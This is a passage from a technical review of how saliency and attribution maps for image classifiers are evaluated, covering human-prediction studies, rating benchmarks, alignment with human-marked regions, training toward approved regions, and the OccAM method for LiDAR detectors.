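The choice of images matters as much as the scoring formula. If a classifier is right 90 per cent of the time, anyone who can recognise the animals can predict 90 per cent of its answers without knowing anything about the classifier. Colin and colleagues chose images so that the network was wrong on half of them, which meant that naming the animal correctly would predict only 50 per cent of its answers.

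### Huskies, leaves and foxes

For the second task, Colin and colleagues chose leaves from two plant families that people could not tell apart by shape, so participants had to find subtler clues, such as the veins or the edge of the leaf. The third task was about failures, and participants had to predict whether a ResNet50 would answer kit fox or red fox, which it often confused. The table shows the average usefulness ratios, with an asterisk for methods that did significantly better than the baseline.

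| Map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Input gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |

The control maps did not help on the huskies, so engagement alone does not explain why Grad-CAM helped there. Colin and colleagues also suggest that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but the evidence for this is weak. The control group did slightly better than the baseline group on the leaves, and the paper reports no significant difference between the two groups on the other tasks.

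The ratios in different columns are hard to compare. The baseline group already predicted 70 to 79 per cent of the answers about leaves, so even perfect predictions would have given an average ratio of only 1.33, below the 1.34 that Grad-CAM reached elsewhere. The smaller ratios for leaves therefore partly reflect a lack of room for improvement. That doesn't explain the results for foxes, where perfect predictions would have given a ratio of 1.67 but no method exceeded 1.00.

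The input gradient was among the least useful methods on the husky task but among the most useful on the leaf task. Colin and colleagues suspect this depends on the size of the features. When a network uses a whole background, a gradient map shows many scattered dots, and people can't tell whether the network is using the background or some combination of small details. A gradient map can pick out fine structures such as veins and leaf edges, which Grad-CAM's coarse grid blurs. SmoothGrad was the only method that helped significantly on both tasks.

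The husky result is encouraging for using maps to find shortcuts, but participants knew that their job was to work out the model's rule, which gave them an advantage over the blinded group in the planted-shortcut study. The shortcut in the husky study was also large, visible and easy to describe in a word or two. The fox result comes from one pair of classes and 15 study images per person. It shows that these maps didn't help with that pair, which is not enough to support the paper's broader claim that they are not useful for understanding failures on ImageNet.

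### Where the network looks and what it sees there

Colin and colleagues checked whether unfaithful maps could explain the failure on foxes by comparing each method's usefulness with its deletion score. They found at most a weak relationship, and possibly a negative one. The least useful methods for the huskies and the leaves were among the best on deletion, and the fox maps had no unusual scores that could explain their failure. Insertion and a third faithfulness measure predicted usefulness no better.

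This is evidence against using deletion scores to choose a method for human users. It doesn't show that faithfulness is irrelevant, because deletion scores depend on the filler and other choices, and the comparison covered only six methods. The methods also differ in how their maps look, which may have mattered more to participants than moderate differences in faithfulness.

Colin and colleagues then tested whether some maps were too complex, measuring complexity by the size of the compressed image file. For the huskies, simpler maps were more useful. The results for the leaves were inconclusive, and the fox maps were not complex enough for complexity to explain their failure.

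They favor the explanation that a map shows where the evidence is but not what it is, as with the cow's brown hide. People who look at the background in the husky and wolf images will quickly notice the snow, so this limitation matters little there. It matters a great deal for two foxes with similar ears, because the network might be using the ears' shape, their width or how pointed they are.

To test this, Colin and colleagues cut out the patches that each method ranked highest in both classes and measured how similar the patches would look to a person. Similarity was 0.24 to 0.31 for huskies and wolves and 0.38 to 0.41 for the foxes. This fits the explanation, since people can learn little from maps that highlight similar-looking patches in both classes. Colin and colleagues suggest that maps may stop being useful once similarity passes a threshold.

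The study's own leaf results are evidence against a fixed threshold. The patches chosen by Integrated Gradients had a similarity of 0.411, slightly above every value for the foxes, yet these maps significantly improved participants' predictions. The correlation across all tasks is also hard to interpret because the tasks differ in their networks, images and how much participants could learn without maps. A better test would be to tell people what the network uses in the fox photographs and see whether their predictions improve.

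Fel, one of the researchers, describes two possible responses in his later thesis. One is to make explanations reveal more, for example with his method CRAFT, which extracts the concepts a network uses and estimates how important each one is. The other is to make the models reason more like people, since the maps may already be adequate.

### Deciding whether a prediction is right

A doctor using a diagnostic system would normally see the map next to the prediction and decide whether to accept the prediction. This test differs from forward simulation because the right decision depends on the true diagnosis as well as on the model. Someone may understand exactly why a classifier calls a bird a warbler and still not know whether it is one.

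Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, studied such decisions with nearly 1,000 participants, using Grad-CAM and three networks with built-in explanations. When participants saw one prediction and its explanation at a time, they found 60 per cent of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In the main task, they saw four predictions for the same image, each with its own explanation, and had to pick the correct one. Kim and colleagues hid the class names so that participants could not answer from general knowledge. Participants chose correctly only about 40 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent expected from guessing.

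The explanations therefore contained some information about which prediction was right, but far too little to rely on. Colin and colleagues object that Kim and colleagues simplified the more complicated explanations. One network uses a decision tree with 511 decision nodes, but participants had to make only the last two decisions, which probably made the network look easier to understand than it is. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) also criticises HIVE for asking people to rate vague qualities on fine scales, which they do inconsistently. This criticism applies to the ratings but not to the 40 per cent figure, which is based on a count of correct choices.

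Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 laypeople and 11 experts whether a ResNet-34 had labelled an image correctly. The researchers had subtly altered some of the images to fool the network. On ImageNet, laypeople who saw only the label and the network's confidence were right 72.44 per cent of the time. Adding a Grad-CAM map raised accuracy only to 72.58 per cent, while three similar training images from the predicted class raised it to 76.08 per cent. On dog breeds, neither maps nor training images improved accuracy.

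The study also had a control similar to Colin and colleagues', in which some participants saw heatmaps from a network that finds the most conspicuous object in a photograph and has no connection with the ResNet-34. They were right 72.06 per cent of the time on ImageNet, not significantly different from the result with Grad-CAM. In a separate analysis of unaltered ImageNet photographs, weighted by how often each kind occurs, people with heatmaps did two to four percentage points better than people with only the confidence score. The heatmaps from the unrelated network also gave a gain in this range, so at least part of the gain may come from directing people's eyes to the object.

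Nguyen and colleagues also tested three common measures of how well a map overlaps with a human-drawn box around the object. These measures correlated poorly with how accurately participants judged the labels. A map can fit the box well without helping people recognise a mistake, because a network that mislabels a husky as a wolf may well be basing that label on the animal.

### Ratings and an automatic judge

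Ratings can fail to reveal differences in people's performance. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) showed maps from Grad-CAM, LIME or Guided Backpropagation to 166 graduates in information and communication technology. After seeing three images from a class with their maps, participants estimated what percentage of that class's images a ResNet50 classifies correctly. The Grad-CAM group was off by 18.1 percentage points on average, the Guided Backpropagation group by 20.3 and the LIME group by 21.3.

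Grad-CAM's advantage over the other two methods was statistically significant, yet the three groups reported practically the same satisfaction and trust. Guided Backpropagation scored best on four of seven mathematical measures, including deletion. The three kinds of evaluation therefore support different conclusions about which method to choose. Kares and colleagues did not include a group without maps, so the results don't show whether even Grad-CAM improved the estimates.

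Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2026) collected ratings on a much larger scale in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*. Their PASTA dataset contains 1,000 images from four existing datasets, with explanations from 20 methods applied to several classifiers. Some are heatmaps, and others are lists of concepts from models that predict concepts before the class. For each image, the researchers computed 46 explanations and selected 21 for rating. Twenty-four trained annotators answered six questions about the selected explanations. Each question received five answers per explanation, for a total of about 633,000 ratings.

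The annotators first judged whether the explanation matched how they would explain the predicted class. They then judged whether it was trustworthy, easy to understand, and understandable to people of different ages and cultures. Finally, they judged how much the explanation changed when the researchers altered the image, once lightly with the prediction still correct, and once strongly with a wrong prediction.

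None of these questions tests whether the annotators learned anything about the classifier. The first is close to a definition of plausibility. The annotators could not judge faithfulness by looking, although the question about trust seems to concern it. They generally preferred heatmaps to lists of concepts, and explanations of a ResNet50 to those of newer transformers, which is useful to know about how people react to explanations.

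Collecting so many ratings is expensive, so Kazmierczak and colleagues trained a network to predict them. They laid the heatmap over the image and passed the result through a vision-language model, which turned it into a list of numbers. They turned lists of concepts into sentences and processed these the same way. A small scoring network then used the numbers and the class label to predict the most common of the five human ratings. To make the test harder, they kept its images and explanation methods out of the training data.

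They tested four vision-language models. The table gives the best rank correlation for each question. A correlation of 1 means the predicted ratings put the explanations in the same order as the human ratings, and 0 means no relationship. The last column shows how well a single annotator matched the most common rating.

| Question | Automatic score | One annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Matches how I would explain the class | 0.50 | 0.84 |
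| Can be trusted | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Easy to understand | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Understandable to a wide range of people | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Change after a light alteration | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| Change after a strong alteration | 0.22 | 0.79 |

The human figures are probably somewhat too high, because the annotator's own rating seems to be among the five used to find the most common rating. Even so, the automatic score is far from being able to replace human raters. It captures some of what people find plausible or trustworthy, but little of what they find easy to understand. Kazmierczak and colleagues attribute this partly to the questions being subjective. Subjectivity can't explain the weak results in the last two rows, where single annotators agreed well with the most common rating.

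The score is also limited because its input contains the picture, the explanation and the label, but nothing about the classifier. More ratings would not remove this limitation. If two classifiers give a picture the same label for different reasons and a method produces the same map for both, at least one of the maps must be wrong, but both get the same score.

One of the paper's own experiments shows what can happen when researchers optimise for approval. RISE, the method from the paper that introduced deletion curves, covers the image with random masks and weights each mask by the class score it leaves. Kazmierczak and colleagues mixed this weight with the predicted rating:

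$$w = \lambda\,S_{\text{PASTA}} + (1-\lambda)\,S_{\text{class}}$$

With $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary RISE, and with $\lambda = 1$ the class score no longer matters. For a photograph labelled "home or hotel", raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 increased the predicted rating from 4.13 to 4.32 but lowered a measure of faithfulness from 0.098 to 0.033. The new map added some highlighted areas and dropped others. For a second image, faithfulness fell only from 0.069 to 0.067. These two examples don't show how often large drops occur.

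Choosing among existing explanations carries less risk. When Kazmierczak and colleagues picked the explanation with the highest predicted rating for each image, average faithfulness was 0.063, compared with 0.058 across all methods. Every candidate came from a method with access to the classifier, so a map that pleased people was less likely to be invented.

### Explanations with a known amount of error

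Comparisons between explanation methods don't clearly show whether more faithful explanations help people, because the methods' maps also differ in sharpness, colour and complexity. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) reports an experiment that varied only how correct the explanation was. The task used synthetic time series, not images. Participants looked at a wavy line and predicted whether an AI would put it in class A or class B.

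The answers did not come from a real AI. Baer and colleagues generated each line as a random walk with 200 points and added a 30-point peak for class A or a 30-point valley for class B at a random place. Random walks have peaks and valleys of their own, so participants could not easily tell which part of the line mattered. A heatmap over the line highlighted that part for them. Because the researchers knew the feature's true location, they could shift the highlighted region by an exact amount, so that it covered 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent of the feature.

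Each of the 200 participants saw heatmaps of one correctness level. They made 20 predictions with feedback and then 20 without. The heatmap stayed visible during the test, unlike in the experiment by Colin and colleagues. It could not reveal the class, because it showed where the feature was but not whether that feature was a peak or a valley. After the test, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used.

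| Overlap with the true feature | Correct predictions | Described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Large errors in the heatmap clearly hurt participants' performance. With an overlap of 70 per cent, they did hardly better than chance, and shifting the heatmap further made little difference. The comparison between 85 and 100 per cent overlap is inconclusive, since the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 15 percentage points to a small gain. This matters because real methods may often differ in overlap by about that much. The study also had no group without heatmaps, so it cannot show whether the inaccurate ones contained too little information or drew attention to the wrong part of the line.

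Individual scores varied widely around the averages. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers, while many of the others stayed close to chance. With an overlap of 70 or 55 per cent, nobody got more than 15 right, so less correct heatmaps reduced the number of people who learned how to predict the AI. Fully correct heatmaps may not have helped more people because participants still had to work out what to look for in the highlighted areas.

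Some people could predict the AI's decisions but did not correctly describe its rule. Of the 23 successful participants with fully correct heatmaps, 12 described the right pattern, nine described a wrong one and two described none. An abstract shape is hard to put into words, so some of the other 11 may have known more than they wrote down. Others may have learned to associate certain shapes with a class without noticing what the shapes had in common.

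Errors in the heatmaps had much less effect on participants' ratings of their own understanding. With fully correct heatmaps, 59 per cent agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With the two least correct versions, 40 and 37 per cent still agreed, although almost nobody in those groups could predict it well. Ratings of the explanations correlated only modestly with prediction accuracy when the heatmaps were fully correct (0.28 to 0.43), and the correlations were mostly close to zero at lower levels of correctness. Users of a real system don't know how correct its explanations are, so they can't tell whether their feeling of understanding is reliable.

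Baer and colleagues chose artificial curves so that participants could not rely on what they already knew. With photographs, errors in a map might do less harm, because people can often recognise the object and ignore a bad map, or more harm, if the map confirms what they already believe about the image. The simulated AI was always right, so a correct explanation of its behaviour was also a correct explanation of the task. The experiment therefore can't show how people react when a faithful map reveals that a model uses the wrong evidence.

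### A preference, a rating and a correct prediction

Participants in the study by Kim and colleagues preferred a model with explanations unless a model without them was 6.2 to 10.9 per cent more accurate. This is evidence of what people would choose, which matters to a company that wants people to adopt its system. But the explanations did little to help participants distinguish right from wrong predictions, so the preference is poor evidence that people would benefit from them. The same caution applies to preference tests of 3D explanations.

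What a rating measures depends on the question people are asked. If they say that a map matches their own reasoning, this supports only its plausibility, as Zhou and colleagues point out about comparisons with human expectations in general. Similarly, a map's agreement with regions that people have marked does not show that it is faithful to the model. If people say that they understand a model, this is evidence of their confidence. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, confidence had little to do with ability unless the explanation was fully correct.

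Correctly predicting a model's output is better evidence that someone has learned how the model behaves than rating its explanation highly. This holds only if the explanation doesn't give away the answer and the images include enough cases in which the model is wrong. Even then, someone who predicts correctly may not be able to describe the model's rule or repair the model.

The cow classifier from the beginning shows why the choice of test images matters. Suppose one person has studied maps that highlight the cow and another has studied maps that highlight the grass. If a researcher tests them on cows in meadows and on empty beaches, both will predict every answer correctly, because the classifier outputs "cow" for the meadow images and not for the beach images. Their predictions differ only for a cow on a beach and for an empty meadow, and only the person who studied the grass maps gets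 those right.

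## Comparing attribution maps with the regions people use

A forward-simulation study needs new participants for every explanation method. Researchers can instead ask people once which parts of an image matter, then compare any number of attribution maps with their answers. How well a model's map matches the human one seems to show whether the model uses sensible evidence. But this assumes that the map is faithful to the model, which the comparison can't establish.

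### Marking, looking and recognising

*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) uses human maps from two games, Clicktionary and ClickMe. In both games, one player sees a photograph and selects the parts that seem important for recognising the object. Those parts appear on a blank canvas, and a partner tries to name the object as quickly as possible. The partner is another person in Clicktionary and the VGG16 network in ClickMe. The importance of a pixel is the probability that a player clicks it.

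Clicktionary covers only 200 ImageNet photographs, while ClickMe covers 196,499, but Fel and colleagues consider the Clicktionary maps more reliable. ClickMe players may learn to select whatever VGG16 recognises, which would make their maps less representative of the regions people use.

People mark the regions they believe matter, and they can be wrong. Müller, Thoß and colleagues, in *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, describe an earlier experiment in which people ranked 50 segments of a scene by importance. They put the main object first and neglected its surroundings. A second group then tried to recognise the scenes as the segments appeared one by one. They needed fewer segments when the order came from a network's attribution map than when it came from the human ranking, because the surroundings helped them recognise the scene.

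Recording eye movements doesn't require people to know how they perceive an image, but people tend to look at the centre of a picture and at conspicuous things unrelated to the task. A third approach is to show only part of an image and test whether people still recognise it. If they do, that part is sufficient for recognition, but they may not rely on it when they can see the whole image.

Fel and colleagues tested how people use the important regions of an image, since two observers can select the same region and still use it differently. They showed 199 people the Clicktionary photographs with between 1 and 100 per cent of the important pixels revealed against a background of scrambled noise. Participants had 550 milliseconds to decide whether the picture showed an animal.

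### Accuracy and alignment in 84 networks

To compare networks with people, Fel and colleagues computed input gradient maps for 84 ImageNet classifiers. They measured the similarity to the ClickMe maps with Spearman's rank correlation $\rho$ across the pixels. People don't fully agree with each other either, so the researchers divided the result by the agreement among people:

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{\rho(\text{network},\ \text{people})}{\rho(\text{half of the people},\ \text{other half})}$$

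The denominator was 0.66, averaged over 1,000 random splits of the participants, so a correlation of 0.25 between a network and people counts as 38 per cent alignment. A network's correlation with people could exceed 0.66, because a map based on half the participants is noisier than one based on all of them.

DenseNet121 had the highest alignment, at 38 per cent. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, alignment fell as accuracy rose. ConvNeXt was the most accurate, at 85.8 per cent, but its alignment was only 22 per cent, the same as that of BagNet33, which was 63 per cent accurate. Clicktionary maps produced a similar trade-off.

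These values are low. As a control, Fel and colleagues averaged the ClickMe maps into a single map, brightest near the centre, and compared it with the map for each photograph. Only 42 of the 84 networks did better than this fixed map, which contains no information about the individual photograph.

Fel and colleagues suggest two explanations for the trade-off. The newer networks may use valid strategies that people don't, or they may exploit shortcuts in ImageNet. Both explanations depend on the gradient maps being accurate, but the maps may be less accurate for the newer networks. The timed test compares people's and networks' answers to partly hidden images, without computing a map of any network. It also showed a trade-off, with BagNet33 the most similar to people. Inaccurate gradient maps therefore can't be the whole explanation, although networks and people may also differ in how they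 cope with the noise around the visible parts.

### The neural harmonizer

Fel and colleagues then trained networks to produce more human maps. Their method, the neural harmonizer, adds a penalty to the usual classification loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1 \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big\| \big[z(P_i(g))\big]^+ - \big[z(P_i(\phi))\big]^+ \Big\|^2 + \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda_2 \sum_j \theta_j^2$$

Here $g$ is the network's gradient map, $\phi$ is the human map, and $P_i$ produces increasingly coarse copies of each, so the maps have to agree in outline as well as in detail. The function $z$ rescales every map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, because gradients and click probabilities have different units. For example, (1, 2, 6) and (10, 20, 60) both become (−0.93, −0.46, 1.39). The plus sign replaces negative values with zero, so only the regions above average count. The last term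 is a standard penalty on large weights $\theta_j$.

A vision transformer (ViT) trained this way improved from 28.7 to 72.6 per cent alignment on ClickMe, and its accuracy rose by 4 per cent. VGG16 and ResNet50 showed similar improvements, while EfficientNetB0 became much better aligned but hardly more accurate. The trade-off between accuracy and alignment therefore results from how people have trained networks so far and is not inevitable. The harmonized ViT also behaved more like people in the timed test, although its training had not included that task.

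### Later evidence on the trade-off

In *Explanation Alignment*, Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan compared attribution maps from 195 ImageNet classifiers with boxes that annotators had drawn around the objects, rather than with human importance maps. They turned each attribution map into a region by keeping only its highest values, then calculated the intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the region and the box divided by the total area they cover. If a region of 100 pixels and a box of 200 share 60 pixels, the IoU is 60/240, or 0.25. A second measure, the pointing game, checks only whether the highest-scoring point lies inside the box.

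They found accurate models with low alignment and inaccurate models with high alignment, so neither accuracy nor alignment can be used as a substitute for the other. This doesn't refute the trade-off that Fel and colleagues found, because a box covers the whole object and doesn't show which parts people use. Alignment also didn't predict how well the models adapted to CIFAR-100, a collection of small images, when given one example per class.

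The choice of attribution method had a large effect on IoU scores, which ranged from 0 to 0.2 with input gradients and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM. Gradient maps of transformers often highlighted rectangular patches, so Bang and colleagues warn against comparing transformers with convolutional networks. This weakens the 2022 comparison where it involves transformers, but it doesn't explain the low alignment of ConvNeXt, which is convolutional.

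In *Shared Interest...Sometimes*, Morrison, Mehra and Perer show that the choice of attribution method can change which network seems closest to human attention. They compared Grad-CAM and XRAI maps from four networks with human attention masks on 100 photographs. XRAI sums Integrated Gradients over image segments. The table gives the average IoU.

| Network | Type | Grad-CAM | XRAI |
|---|---|---|---|
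| Swin | Transformer | 0.264 | 0.079 |
| CaiT | Transformer | 0.101 | 0.082 |
| ResNet-101 | Convolutional | 0.216 | 0.197 |
| EfficientNet B6 | Convolutional | 0.189 | 0.221 |

Swin aligns most closely with people under Grad-CAM and least closely under XRAI, on the same photographs. Morrison and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks align better with people under XRAI and transformers under Grad-CAM. The claim about transformers holds for Swin but not for CaiT, which has the lowest Grad-CAM score of any network they tested. They call the work preliminary, but Swin's reversal is enough to show that an alignment score depends on the attribution method as well as the network.

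### What a match or a mismatch can mean

The cow classifier from the beginning illustrates the difficulty. Suppose people have marked the cow as the important region. The model may rely on the cow or on the grass, and the attribution map may or may not correctly show which one it uses.

| | The map is right | The map is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The model relies on the cow** | Match: the model is sound | Mismatch: a sound model looks faulty |
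| **The model relies on the grass** | Mismatch: the map reveals the fault | Possible match: the two errors cancel |

The overlap score can't distinguish between the two mismatches or between the two matches. The bottom-right cell is the most dangerous because people are unlikely to investigate a model whose map looks sensible. This case is also plausible, since Guided Backpropagation can outline an object even when most of the network's weights are random.

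The engineer can find out which row the model is in by keeping the cow and replacing the grass with other natural backgrounds. The original toy classifier's score falls from 0.9 to 0.3, while that of a classifier with the two weights exchanged falls only to 0.7. Once the engineer knows the row, they can use the overlap score to check whether the map was right. If the map matches the cow but the classifier's score collapses without grass, the model relies on the wrong region and the map fails to show it. The engineer should also remove the cow and keep the grass, because a model that can classify the image from either one alone will pass the first test.

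An experiment by Bang and colleagues shows why a mismatch should be checked with this second measurement. They trained one model to recognise smiles on a dataset where nearly all the smiling people had black hair, and another on a balanced dataset. The biased model's Grad-CAM maps never peaked on the mouth, while the balanced model's did so in 26.3 per cent of the photographs. They argue that such scores can reveal a bias nobody suspected.

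Three more models trained on the balanced dataset all had an accuracy of 92 or 93 per cent. The maps peaked on the mouth in 84.0 per cent of the photographs for the first model, 0.2 per cent for the second and 39.0 per cent for the third. The second model's maps peaked on the nose in 54.3 per cent. Its mouth score is almost the same as the biased model's, even though its training data did not contain the hair shortcut. The biased model could be identified by its accuracy on balanced photographs, which was 66.2 per cent, compared with 92.4 per cent for the balanced model.

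People's markings can also be wrong, as in the experiment with the ranked scene segments. The table relies on the assumption that the marked region is a proper basis for the label. Testing this assumption requires showing people the region on its own. Showing it to the network as well can help locate errors in the map.

### Classifying 5 per cent of a photograph

Müller and colleagues at the Dresden University of Technology compared attribution maps with the regions people use in 60 photographs of objects (lighthouses and windmills), indoor scenes (offices and dining rooms) and landscapes (deserts and wheat fields). In an earlier study, 25 people had classified the same photographs while a camera tracked their eyes, and had outlined the most relevant area. Grad-CAM and XRAI maps came from a ResNet-152 trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. For each source, the researchers kept the highest-ranked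 5 per cent of the photograph and blacked out the rest.

In the harder of two experiments, 24 people saw a word such as "windmill", then one of these fragments, and decided whether they matched. Wrong words always came from the same type of scene as the fragment, so people could not rule out "desert" just by noticing furniture. Guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time for people but only about 1 per cent of the time for the network, which had to place the right class among its top five out of 365.

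| Source of the region | People: objects | People: indoor | People: landscapes | Network: objects | Network: indoor | Network: landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye movements | 96.0% | 93.8% | 87.1% | 35% | 0% | 5% |
| Drawing | 95.8% | 91.0% | 89.6% | 80% | 0% | 15% |
| Grad-CAM | 85.0% | 94.0% | 85.0% | 30% | 0% | 15% |
| XRAI | 92.5% | 83.8% | 80.6% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Neither Grad-CAM nor XRAI was better for people in general. Grad-CAM often selected the lower part of a lighthouse and missed the top, but in dining rooms it tended to select the dishes on the table. XRAI tended to select areas with clear edges, such as chair seats, windows and dark computer screens, which are hard to identify in isolation. When people later rated how well each fragment depicted its class, their ratings followed the same pattern.

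Surprisingly, the network recognised lighthouses and windmills better from the regions people had drawn than from those its own maps ranked highest. This suggests that some of the mismatch between people and the maps comes from errors in the maps (the top right cell of the table above). The evidence is limited because there were only 20 photographs of objects and the network may have reacted to the black surroundings. The network can also recognise an object from a region that it does not use in the full photograph.

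The results for indoor scenes suggest the opposite. Five per cent of the image was too little for the network, so Müller and colleagues gradually enlarged the regions. Once the regions covered about 25 per cent of the image, the network did best with those chosen by XRAI, even though people had found the small XRAI fragments the hardest. The map may mark evidence that the network can use and people can't. A single overlap score for all 60 photographs would mix these two cases.

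Regions based on eye movements and regions drawn by hand were about equally useful to people, but the network recognised only 35 per cent of the objects from the eye-movement regions, compared with 80 per cent from the drawn ones. The two kinds of region overlapped considerably, but the eye-movement regions were often scattered blobs. Müller and colleagues suspect that this fragmentation made the objects harder for the network to recognise. If so, the "human region" that a researcher compares with a network depends partly on how the recording software draws it.

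### Training models towards approved regions

If the right regions are known, developers can reward a model for producing maps that highlight them. Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, do this with segmentation masks, which mark the exact outline of an object. For each training image, they compute a Grad-CAM map and take its mean value inside the mask, $\alpha$, and outside it, $\beta$. Training then minimises

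$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda(\beta - \alpha),$$

averaged over the images. With a mean of 0.6 on the cow and 0.1 elsewhere, the added term is $-0.5\lambda$, so the model gains by moving the heat onto the cow.

Six networks were each trained on three datasets: breast ultrasound scans, pet breeds and flowers. The attribution maps changed greatly. For a ResNet trained on the pets, their IoU with the mask rose from 10.8 to 67.2 per cent. Average accuracy was higher than with ordinary training in 16 of the 18 combinations of network and dataset, although not all the gains were statistically significant.

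Hundal and colleagues also compared CAMAL with a method that takes its target regions from CLIP, whose maps are often incomplete or highlight the background. With a ViT on the pets, the IoU was 80.2 per cent for CAMAL and 3.2 per cent for the CLIP-guided method, but their accuracies were 85.5 and 85.9 per cent. Across all combinations, each method was more accurate about half the time. If using the right region explained the better accuracy, such a large difference in the maps should have affected accuracy more.

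The researchers used deletion and insertion tests to check whether the models depended on the highlighted regions. Compared with the CLIP-guided method, CAMAL's area under the deletion curve was 39 per cent smaller and its area under the insertion curve was 35.3 per cent larger. Compared with ordinary training, which is the more relevant baseline for judging whether CAMAL helps, the improvements were only 13.6 and 6.4 per cent.

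Even this improvement could come from a change in the map alone. Suppose a network recognises cats by their faces both before and after the training. Before the training, its map is scattered, so deleting the highest-ranked pixels leaves most of the face intact and the score falls slowly. Afterwards, the map covers the whole cat, so deletion removes the face early and the score falls quickly. The deletion result improves although the network still uses only the face. A fairer test would delete the same pixels for both versions of the network, or put the same cats on new backgrounds.

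A small change to the toy cow classifier shows how training could alter a map without altering the model's decisions. Let

$$f(c,g) = 0.1 + 0.2\,c + 0.6\,\min(1,\,2g).$$

When the cow and the grass are each fully present or absent, this gives the same four scores as the original formula. But at $g = 1$ the grass term is flat, so the gradient for the grass drops from 0.6 to zero and a gradient map highlights only the cow. A loss that penalises background gradients would favour this version, even though its score depends on the presence of grass as much as before. Grad-CAM can also miss the model's use of the grass, but for a different reason. The patches of a transformer exchange information before the layer from which CAMAL takes the map, so a patch on the cow can carry information about the grass.

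This is only a possibility for CAMAL. There is some evidence that the harmonizer changed more than the map, because the harmonized ViT also behaved more like people when shown only parts of an image. It may have learned to use the same features as people, or it may have become better at handling missing pixels.

In *Saliency-R1*, Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to vision-language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Their map estimates how much each image patch contributes directly to the words of the answer by way of the written reasoning. They collected 8,080 questions with boxes around the relevant part of the image. During training, the model generates eight responses to a question and is rewarded for a correct answer, the right format, and the share of the map that falls inside the box.

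In the larger of the two trained models, with 7 billion parameters, the map's highest point fell inside the box in 38.6 per cent of test cases, up from 24.5 per cent in the original model. Training with rewards for only the answer and format raised the share to 32.6 per cent. Compared with that training, the reward for the map also raised average performance on nine benchmarks by 1.5 per cent.

The share of the map inside the box measures agreement with the annotators, though Gong and colleagues treat a high share as a sign of faithful reasoning. To check the mapping method, they ran deletion and insertion tests on the smaller model before this training, and their map did as well as or better than most alternatives. Those tests can't show that the trained model depends more on the boxed region, and a map that was faithful before training may stop being faithful once the model is rewarded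 based on it.

One of their variants is better evidence that the training changes more than the map. It was rewarded only for the map, not for correct answers, yet its average on the nine benchmarks was 0.6 per cent below the full method's. In the published scores, the full method averages about 68.6 and the model before reinforcement learning 66.0. Rewarding the map therefore seems to have improved the answers as well. It is unclear whether the model did better because it used the boxed region more. Testing the original and trained models with that region covered, and separately with everything around it covered, would show whether dependence on the region had grown.

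## LiDAR detectors: explaining false detections by removing 3D points

OccAM, an early method for explaining LiDAR object detectors, works by deleting points from the laser scan. Unlike pixels removed from a photograph, deleted points don't need to be replaced with filler.

### From points to boxes

A LiDAR object detector receives a point cloud from a scanner, usually on a vehicle. Each point has three coordinates and a reflectance value, which records how strongly the surface reflected the laser light. For each detection, the detector outputs a class label such as "car" or "pedestrian", a confidence score, and a 3D box with a centre, a size and a heading.

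A detector can produce a false detection, which is a box that doesn't match a real object of that class, or it can miss an object. A map can show which points produced a false detection, but it can't explain a missed object because there is no box, although a missed pedestrian may well be the more dangerous error.

Gradient maps are hard to obtain from LiDAR detectors. *OccAM's Laser* (Schinagl, Krispel and colleagues, 2022) notes that several parts of a complex detector contribute to the final box, and that some detectors begin with a step that has no usable derivative. For example, if that step sorts points into grid cells, a point that moves slightly either stays in its cell or jumps to the next one. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (You, Xu and Demetriou, 2026) still computed Integrated Gradients for two common detectors, PointPillars and SECOND. But a method that only needs to run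 the detector works on any design.

### How OccAM scores a point

OccAM divides the space around the scanner into 20-centimetre cubes called voxels and randomly keeps or deletes all the points in each voxel together. Deleting points individually would take far more runs and would almost never remove the whole side of a car while leaving the rest intact. OccAM shifts and rotates the grid before every run so that the same points don't always share a voxel, which means individual points can get different scores.

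The share of voxels it keeps depends on distance. The number of laser points on a surface of a given size falls with the square of the distance, and a car 10 metres away fills about four times as many voxels as one 50 metres away. With the same removal rate everywhere, the detector might find the near car in every run and the distant car in none, and neither result would reveal which points matter. Schinagl and colleagues therefore set the probability of keeping a voxel at distance $r$ to

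$$P(r) = \frac{\lambda}{\rho(r)},$$

where $\rho(r)$ is the average density of filled voxels at that distance. They chose $\lambda$ so that OccAM keeps 15 per cent of the voxels at 25 metres. Where the density is half as high, it keeps 30 per cent.

After each deletion, the detector runs again, and OccAM compares the new detections with the original one. The similarity is zero unless a new box has the same class and overlaps the old box. Otherwise it is

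$$s = \tilde{c}\;\cdot\;\max(1-\lVert C-\tilde{C}\rVert,\,0)\;\cdot\;\mathrm{IoU}_{\text{aligned}}\;\cdot\;\max(1-|\theta-\tilde{\theta}|,\,0).$$

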